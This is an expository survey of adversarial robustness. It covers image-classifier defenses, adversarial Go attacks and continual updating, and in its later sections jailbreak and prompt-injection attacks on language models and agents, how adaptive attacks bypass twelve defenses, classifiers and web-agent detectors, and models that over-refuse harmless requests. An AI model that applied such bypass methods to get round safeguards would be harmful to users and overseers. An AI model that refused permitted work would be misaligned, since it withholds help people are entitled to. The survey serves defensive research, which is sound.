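
Fort accepts that the defense is somewhat vulnerable to adaptive attacks but argues that its remaining robustness is meaningful. The re-evaluation used a model based on a quick public demonstration. Fort attacked a stronger model, which used all 54 layers of ResNet152, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with the budget correctly enforced.

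That figure is also only an upper bound, and it comes from the defense's own designer. If the true value is close to 20%, it is less than half of both the 48% first claimed for this defense and the 42.67% that the best adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model had at the time. The two sides tested different models, so their figures can both be right. Neither figure supports the original claim that the defense matches or beats the best robust models.

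*Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis (Jabary, 2025), also reproduced the defense and concluded that robustness without adversarial training remained out of reach. The thesis compared eight training methods and got the best results by combining noise, random reordering of the resolutions and brief adversarial training. The reordering was in the public code but not in the paper, and it reduced robustness when used alone. The main tests covered only CIFAR-10, partly because the model needed a processor with at least 80 GB of memory. The thesis still supports the view that the architecture cannot replace adversarial training.

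Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two images altered within the usual limit on perturbation size. The alterations had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" for one image and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same wrong answers as the model. If a change makes a house look like a road, a classifier that answers "road" is arguably right.

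The objection has some merit, since Bartoldson and colleagues judged more than a quarter of the successful attacks on their best network to be invalid. But two images cannot show how often this happens with the multi-resolution defense, and a short list of answers makes agreement easier. Invalid images could save the original claim on CIFAR-10 only if they made up most of the successful attacks, which nobody has shown.

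### What recognizable changes can prove

The low-resolution copies offer a simple explanation for why attacks on this defense look meaningful even though the defense is not very robust. Each value in the 4 × 4 copy summarizes a block of about 8 × 8 pixels in the original. An attack that follows the gradient through that copy pushes all the pixels in each block in roughly the same direction, which produces broad shapes instead of static. The noise and shifts also suppress fine patterns that work only at one exact position.

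Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments support this explanation. They attacked seven undefended ImageNet classifiers together, building the change to the image as a sum of patterns at many resolutions and adding noise and shifts during the attack. The results were recognizable pictures of the target classes. An attacker's search method can therefore make the changes look meaningful even without a defense, and this defense builds a similar search into its own gradient.

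Ganz and colleagues showed that training a network to have recognizable gradients can make it more robust, but not that every network with such gradients is robust. A gradient gives only the directions an attack is likely to try first, while robust accuracy depends on every permitted change, including those that look like static. Recognizable changes are a good reason to study a defense further, but an adaptive attack still has to test it.

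### Checks for both sides

After their own mistake, Zhang and colleagues recommend saving every attacked image as a file and checking the files with a separate program, which can catch an error like the one in the first re-evaluation. The program needs only the original images, the altered images and the budget. It computes the largest change to any color value and rejects an image if that change exceeds 8/255, so it would have caught the error in the second round. It should share no code with the attack, because a shared function could repeat the mistake of comparing each image with the wrong starting point.

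The saved images are equally useful to a defense's designers, who can run the defense on each file many times to see whether a correct answer depends on a lucky draw of noise. They can also dispute particular images instead of only a percentage. Fort needed access to the attack's private code to find the error, but anyone with the image files could have found it by subtracting one picture from another.

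## Do defenses hold against kinds of attack they were not trained on?

The corrected attack on the multi-resolution defense changed no color value by more than 8/255, the limit the defense's designers chose. A real attacker can make other kinds of changes, such as moving pixels or shifting colors. Training against one kind of change often gives little protection against another, and training against many kinds lowers standard accuracy further.

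### Two budgets compared

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 each permit changes that the other forbids. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 color values of an image by 8 levels each. With values scaled from 0 to 1, that change has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly moves each value by only about 2.3 levels. But the ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker change 63 values by 16 levels each, or a single value by half its range, and both changes exceed the ℓ∞ budget.

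Which budget is more dangerous depends on the classifier. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, as in the earlier example with 3,072 weights. An ℓ2 attacker can shift it by ε times the length of the weight vector:

| Linear classifier | Largest shift, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Largest shift, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of size 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
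| One weight of size 0.55, the rest zero | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Only the ℓ∞ attacker can reverse an image's score of 0.5 from the first classifier, and only the ℓ2 attacker can reverse a score of 0.1 from the second.

Other changes fit neither budget. A spatial attack, for example, moves pixels slightly instead of recoloring them. Where a black area meets a white one, moving the edge by one pixel changes some values by the full 255 levels, although people barely notice.

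### Training on several attacks at once

One remedy is to train on every known attack. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compared three ways of doing this on CIFAR-10: picking one attack at random at each step, minimizing the average loss over all the attacks, and minimizing the highest loss. They also tested their own method, perceptual training. The last column gives the share of images that a network classified correctly under all four attacks. The perturbation limits were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2.

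| Training | Standard accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recoloring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| ℓ2 only | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Four attacks, random choice | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
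| Four attacks, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Training on the highest loss raised accuracy under all four attacks from 1.0% to 21.4%, and its standard accuracy was only 2.8 points below that of ℓ∞ training. But accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack alone fell by nearly half. Minimizing the average or highest loss also multiplies training time by the number of attacks, because each image needs an adversarial example for each attack.

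### Training against perceptual distance

Perceptual training replaces the list of attacks with one broad set, which aims to include every change that people would not notice. No formula describes that set exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate it with a distance called LPIPS:

1. Run both images through a neural network and record the internal values at every layer.
2. Rescale the values at each image position to unit length, and then adjust for the size of each layer.
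3. Join them into one long list φ(x) for each image, and take the ℓ2 distance between the lists, d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Training then solves the usual min-max problem, but the attacker may make any change that keeps d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The network that measures the distance can be the classifier itself or a separate one, such as the older classifier AlexNet.

To check the distance against human judgment, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average distance computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference.

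Perceptual training did as well as or better than training on all four attacks, although it used none of them. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 32.5% accuracy under five attacks combined, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an undefended network.

However, the four attacks resembled the training more than they seem to. Almost every image that was vulnerable to an ℓ2 or spatial attack was also vulnerable to a perceptual one, so the perceptual changes used in training nearly covered both. An attack that searched these perceptual changes thoroughly cut the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 9.8%. The method also does not cover visible changes that leave the label intact, such as a sticker on part of the image.

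### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of six attacks that designers should leave out of training. The attacks include elastic warping, changes to a compressed JPEG file, and artificial fog and snow. The attacker adjusts the fog to fool the particular classifier, whereas the corruptions on which AdvProp improved accuracy were random.

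Attacks differ in difficulty, so the benchmark compares each model with specialists, networks trained against the attack in question:

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the specialists' best accuracies at those strengths)

A score of 50 means half the specialists' accuracy. These are results on the 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Training | Standard accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average score, six unseen attacks |
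|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the ℓ∞ score but lowered both standard accuracy and the score on unseen attacks. A tester who ran only ℓ∞ attacks would have preferred the worse network. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to ℓ2 training doubled the computation but gained almost nothing.

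Compared with an undefended network, AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations instead of adversarial examples, raised standard accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1% and the unseen-attack score from 13.2 to 23.2. Its unseen-attack score was still less than half that of ℓ2 training, and its score on the JPEG attack stayed at 1.8.

Kaufmann and colleagues later added eighteen new attacks to the benchmark. In the abstract of *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, they report that a range of techniques can improve robustness to attacks not used in training.

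The bleakest result comes from a larger test, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), which ran 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each) on 16 defended CIFAR-10 models. It too compared each model with specialists, but it also recorded each model's score on the attack where it did worst. The highest of these worst-case scores was 3.30, from a model with perceptual training and 72.47% standard accuracy.

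The 3.30% figure is a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, though people sometimes quote it as the model's own accuracy. If the specialist scored 60% on that attack, the model scored about 2%, while random guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

The worst case is severe partly because the test includes very strong attacks, with ℓ∞ budgets up to about 25/255, three times what most of the models had trained on. Average scores were much higher. The best, 67.76, came from a model with 88.87% standard accuracy that had trained on three kinds of attack and extra data. In separate experiments, Dai and colleagues found that more training images raised the average score but not the worst-case score, so the remedy that worked best for a single budget does not solve the worst-case problem.

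### Superhuman Go programs

The trade-off between robustness and standard accuracy can explain some failures in image classification, but it explains less in the board game Go, where playing well includes beating opponents who exploit mistakes. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, yet in 2023 researchers trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, but otherwise plays so poorly that it loses to amateurs.

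Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- **Prepared positions.** KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions that contained the ring attack.
- **Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
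- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

The first two defenses worked well against the adversaries used in training. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries, which could query the defended network but not see its weights. Their success depended on how much the defended program searched before each move, measured in "visits":

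| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
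| Nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so these wins came against a strong program. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. Training that adversary took 6% of the computation used to train KataGo.

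The other adversaries found variations of the same ring attack, in which the rings differed in size or in the stones inside them. Human players find all these variations about equally easy to counter. The networks had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule, so even a new version of a familiar attack could defeat them.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning once the nine-round program searched more. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. They suggest training on a much larger collection of attacks or updating the program while adversaries are still learning to exploit it.

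### Updating the model after a new attack

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that no single model is likely to withstand every future attack, so designers should plan for fast repair. They set four requirements:

1. The model resists all earlier attacks, with an error rate of at most δₖ.
2. It has some resistance to a new attack from the start, with an error rate of at most δᵤ, a looser limit.
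3. Within a fixed time Δt of the new attack's appearance, an updated model brings the error rate back down to δₖ.
4. Standard accuracy stays above a set level throughout.

The defense is weakest before the update, when only the looser limit applies. The defender first has to notice the attacks, and may see only the altered inputs, without their originals or correct labels. An attacker who knows that the model learns from incoming data can also feed it harmful examples. Training on a new attack can also weaken the model's defense against old ones.

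Dai and colleagues therefore also describe an easier version of the problem, in which the defender learns how the new attack works, for example from a published paper. The defender can then use the attack on its own labeled training images, which avoids the problems of missing labels and harmful examples. This doesn't help against an attack that its inventor keeps secret.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested this easier version in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, then introduced three more attacks one at a time. Each update trained the network on a mix of the new and old attacks for ten passes through the data. Throughout, they penalized the network for how far the known attacks moved its class scores from their values on the unaltered image.

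| Stage | Standard accuracy | ℓ2 | Spatial | ℓ∞ | Recoloring | All four | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ2 | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% | 17.2 |
| Spatial added | 86.0% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% | 3.5 |
| ℓ∞ added | 86.6% | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% | 2.9 |
| Recoloring added | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 |

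The updates were quick but did not steadily improve robustness. Training the network on the spatial attack cut its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, which it had not yet trained on, by more than half. Accuracy under all four attacks rose only from 31.3% to 34.9% over the three updates, so most of the final robustness was present before them.

The penalty accounted for much of the difference. Without it, the initial network had 91.2% standard accuracy but only 2.1% accuracy under the spatial attack before any update. When Dai and colleagues updated that network on the spatial attack alone, its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty, the same update reduced accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 69.8% to 62.2%.

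Their theory explains why the penalty might help. It bounds the difference between a network's losses under two attacks by how far each attack can move the network's scores. But training can shrink that distance only for attacks the defender knows, so the theory gives no guarantee for a new one. The spatial test used only 20 steps, and a stronger attack might lower the 48.2%.

Retraining from scratch on the highest loss over all four attacks took 61 hours, while the initial training and three updates took 27 hours in total. Retraining gave better combined robustness (37.4%) but lower standard accuracy (84.3%). On two other image datasets, it gave better results than updating. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) instead combines specialized parts of a network for different attacks. It reports better robustness than earlier methods over several attack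 sequences, with high standard accuracy, including on ImageNet.

Fast repair has also worked on language models, at least against close copies of a known attack. *Rapid Response* (2024) studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Given one example of each jailbreak strategy, two of the methods it tested cut the success rate of similar attacks more than fifteenfold. The models also generally refused more harmless requests, a loss much like an image classifier's drop in standard accuracy.

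## Can language models be made harder to attack without becoming less useful?

A robust language model refuses harmful requests even when a user tries a jailbreak, and it ignores prompt injections, which are instructions an outsider has planted in a document, email or web page. Injections are most dangerous for agents, which are models that can browse, send email or run code for a user.

For language models, usefulness takes the place of standard accuracy. A defense can make a model less useful by causing it to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), lowering its scores on ordinary tasks, or adding delay and computation.

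Because an attacker can write anything, the threat model for text defines which text the attacker controls and how many attempts they get, rather than a perturbation budget such as 8/255. The number of attempts matters a lot, since an attack with an independent 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

### Twelve defenses under tailored attacks

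Many published defenses looked almost perfect until someone attacked them with their design in mind. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve of them. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks mostly succeeded more than 90% of the time:

| How the defense works | Defenses | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|
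| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
| A check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

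The rows are not directly comparable because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defense on its own benchmark. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and did not measure how much effort each defense added for the attacker. These defenses may therefore still stop casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for that limited purpose.

The designers had repeated an old mistake from image classification by testing their defenses on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attacks that used little computation and were not adapted to the defense. The three defenses that rely on training also used training attacks that were too weak or fixed in advance, unlike the adversarial training that has held up for image classifiers.

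### Training on attacks

Searching for attacks in text is slow, so some defenses work on the model's internal activations instead. Latent adversarial training perturbs those activations during training, much as FreeLB and ALUM perturbed word embeddings to improve accuracy. Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful text. Neither idea has done well against strong attacks. The tailored attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded 100% of the time, so it hardly matters how well the defense preserves the model's usefulness. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried perturbing embeddings as a faster way to train against prompt injection and found it ineffective.

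Their own method trains the model to separate instructions from data. The software around the model puts the user's request in one labeled field and untrusted text in another, and training teaches the model to obey only the first. Meta-SecAlign, the earlier defense of this kind, pairs each injected text with a good response, which does the user's task, and a bad one, which obeys the injection. Both methods minimize

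loss = −log σ( β · [ G(trained model, injected text) − G(reference) ] )

Here G is the log-probability of the good response minus that of the bad one, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and β is 0.1. Both methods use the undefended model as the reference, but Meta-SecAlign runs it on the text with the injection, while SecPO runs it on the same text without the injection.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the undefended model prefers the bad response with the injection present (G = −80) and strongly prefers the good one without it (G = 180). If the trained model has reached G = 100, the expression in brackets is 180 for Meta-SecAlign, so the loss is almost zero and further training barely changes the model. For SecPO, the expression is −80 and the loss is about 8, so training keeps pushing the model away from the injection.

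Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each training example, one language model proposed injections and another scored their effect on the current version of the defended model, and training used the best of 240 attempts. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. They then reused the saved attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which took 7 hours on 8 processors:

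| Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on six ordinary benchmarks | 88.9% | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| Success of fixed injections | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Success of adaptive injections, average of three attacks | 99.4% | 92.6% | 9.2% |
| Success of adaptive injections on agent tasks | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

Most of the adaptive attacks had 800 attempts at each task. The defended model scored about as well as the undefended one on ordinary work, although its score on one set of math problems fell by 0.9 points. Robust image classifiers have not matched undefended ones this closely on ordinary images. One likely reason is that the labeled fields show which text in a language model's input is untrusted, while an image has no label showing which part of a pixel's value came from an attacker.

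These results are strong, but they are not independent because Chen and colleagues ran the tests themselves. All the attacks in the table were automated, and none had access to the model's weights. The figure for agent tasks comes from 80 cases, so its margin of error is about six points.

Ordinary benchmarks can also miss some loss of usefulness. If a user asks for a translation of an email that happens to contain a command, the model should translate the command, neither obeying it nor leaving it out. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested four injection defenses for this. All four made models obey fewer planted commands, by an average of 24 to 50 points, but also made them ignore more of the text they should have processed. SecAlign, a relative of Meta-SecAlign, had the largest security gain and still increased the share of text processed correctly, because it corrected many cases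 in which the undefended model had obeyed the command. With another defense, DefensiveTokens, most of the commands that models stopped obeying were ignored rather than processed.

### Classifiers that check the conversation

Anthropic protects its models against jailbreaks with separate classifiers, trained on artificial conversations based on a written list of rules. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked the user's prompt with one classifier and the model's answer with another. It increased the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

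Testers later got past this design with jailbreaks in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. Disguising the content also made the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. They responded with a classifier that evaluates the prompt and answer together, then reduced the computation required in two steps. In the final system, a linear probe first computes a weighted sum of values the guarded model has already produced. Only the 5.5% of traffic the probe flags goes to a larger classifier.

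| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here means one that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions about weapons, such as chemical or biological ones, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older design added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, while the newest adds less than 1%, a large enough difference that the saving is certain.

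The gain in robustness is less certain because the last row is based on one jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 jailbreaks on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The drop in refusals is also smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

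A low average rate of blocked requests can hide frequent blocks for people whose work is close to a forbidden subject. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the new model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions. Two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The remaining blocks covered virology and toxicology.

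Anthropic also avoids part of the trade-off by applying different safeguards to different users. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards, while organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

### Limits on planted text

Other designers leave the model unchanged and restrict the system around it. CaMeL derives a plan of action from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text, so an instruction planted in that text cannot add a step. Progent checks each action against a policy that it updates as the task proceeds. These rules do not depend on the model recognizing an injection.

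The restrictions also interfere with legitimate work, since many tasks require an agent to decide what to do next from what it has just read. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, CaMeL was the most effective defense overall but reduced usefulness more than any other defense on four of five models. Progent lowered scores on ordinary tasks by up to 7 points.

It is less clear whether such designs withstand a determined attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that their published evaluations may repeat the mistake made with earlier defenses, and proposes a test in which the attacker knows the policy. Even a perfect policy on actions can miss attacks, because an injection can corrupt an answer, such as a medical diagnosis, without triggering any forbidden action.

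A model can also spend extra time reasoning about whether a step serves the user's task. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) develops such a defense and compares defenses under attacks that adapt to them. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 test cases would have taken too many resources, so the comparison uses 40 vulnerable ones, and each case changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. The extra reasoning delays responses to harmless requests.

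Filtering the text first can take less time. *MINE* (2026) removes suspicious passages before the model answers. On short, harmless documents it took 0.52 seconds per request, compared with 0.93 for another filter and 0.39 for repeating the user's request after the document. On long documents it was the fastest of the three. Its designers also attacked it using full knowledge of the method, and succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones.

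### Agents that browse the web

Web agents have fared much worse. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., November 2026) tested defenses on imitation websites with pop-ups that looked harmless but led to an attacker's page or download. One agent saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful step, such as entering a password, before the defense raised an alarm.

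The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average for both agents when they had up to ten rounds to adapt each page, compared with about 80% for fixed pages. The fixed pages succeeded so often because many detectors never raised an alarm and warnings in the prompt had no effect. Adaptation raised the success rate most against the defenses that had seemed to work. Against SnapGuard, a detector that analyzes screenshots, success rose from 16% to 81% for one agent and from 24% to 78% for the other. Both agents used a model with only 8 billion parameters, so these figures may overstate how often the attacks would succeed against the strongest current models, but the adapted pages also worked on two other models without further changes.

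Zhang and colleagues then retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages, and attack success fell from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 77% for the other, up from 1.1%. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The zero also comes from the fixed attack pages, which are easier to defend against than a new attack adapted to the retrained detector.

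### Results for current models

OpenAI trains against injections on a much larger scale. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained with about as much computation as some of the company's largest training runs of that kind. It learned by competing against a group of defending models, which earned rewards for resisting attacks and completing their original tasks. OpenAI then used the attacking model's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reported no loss of normal capabilities.

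GPT-6 Astra continued this approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attempted prompt injections in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

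The card also reports fewer needless refusals, so Astra improved on its predecessor in both respects. That passes the weaker test, a comparison with an earlier defended model, but it does not isolate the effect of the defense, because Astra is also more capable and the card does not compare it with an undefended version. The Gray Swan attacks also came from competitions held months before Astra's release, so nobody had tailored them to it. But OpenAI separately ran jailbreak tests with attackers that adjusted to Astra's answers, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

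Anthropic's recent models have not always improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also refused more harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but Anthropic found that it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

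### Why human testers still matter

Nasr and colleagues held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended models. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the people collectively succeeded in all of them. In a copy of an earlier competition, however, the specially trained attacker GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Such an attacker can therefore beat people at a well-defined task, but this does not make human testing unnecessary.

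An automated attacker is no longer an independent test once a developer trains a model on its attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but that rate is weak evidence of how well it would resist a different kind of attacker. Human experts found jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-classifier cascade that earlier testers had missed. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program had submitted 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight forbidden questions. Outside experts later found some, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools.

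People also have to check the scoring. Chen and colleagues read 1,024 model outputs by hand and found that the standard automatic rule had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks, often because the word it searches for appeared inside a longer one. If a language model does the scoring, an attack can fool that model instead of the target.

### Defenses with low costs and serious tests

Anthropic's newest classifiers add almost no computation or refusals. Among low-overhead defenses, they have the best human testing, with an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the complete system. However, they protect against only a narrow range of dangerous requests and don't address most prompt injections.

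SecPO has the best evidence of greatly improving robustness to injections with little loss of usefulness, because it was tested against adaptive attacks and compared with the undefended model. Outside experts still need to test it. OpenAI's training probably achieves something similar in a far more capable model, but the company's figures are not enough to determine how much the defense itself reduces usefulness, if at all. CaMeL offers stronger protection than most alternatives for users who can accept an agent that completes fewer tasks.

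## Can proof end the cycle of defense and attack?

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it. A certified defense gives a lower bound by proving, for a given image, that no change within the budget alters the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is correct and has such a proof. If that is 5,500 of 10,000 images, robust accuracy on them is at least 55%, and no future attack within the threat model can push it below that. The corrected re-evaluation of the multi-resolution defense, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), lists certification and randomized smoothing alongside adversarial training as the established routes to robustness.

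A certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong. If a network confidently labels a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees only that it will give nearby images the same label, as Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

### Exact and conservative proofs

For a linear classifier, the proof is one line of arithmetic. The earlier example had 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and gave an image a score of 0.5. The decision boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 / (0.01 × √3,072) ≈ 0.90 from the image, so no smaller change can flip the label.

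Deep networks are much harder to verify. Most use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. If 50 units could be on or off within the budget, an exact checker might have to consider 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Practical certifiers are therefore conservative. They either prove that an answer is stable or decline to certify it, and they sometimes decline when the answer is stable.

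### Randomized smoothing

The most widely used certificate comes from a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every color value, classify many noisy copies with a base network, and return the most common label. If the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, the vote can't change for any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

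R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. When p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change 1,000 pixels by about 8 levels each, or 100 pixels by about 25 levels each.

The proof looks for the worst base network that is consistent with these probabilities:

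1. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. The base network gives the top class to 99% of the original cloud. For the attacker, the best place for the other 1% is directly in the path of the move, so that every copy more than 2.33σ along that direction gets another label.
3. After the move, the center of the cloud is 2.33σ − ‖δ‖ from that boundary. The top class keeps more than half the votes as long as ‖δ‖ is below 2.33σ.

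In the worst case, a move of length 1.0 leaves the top class with 63% of the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

Attackers broke many other random defenses, but those had no such proof. This defense assumes nothing about the base network, so it works for networks of any size. The noise is also far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, its typical length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 28.

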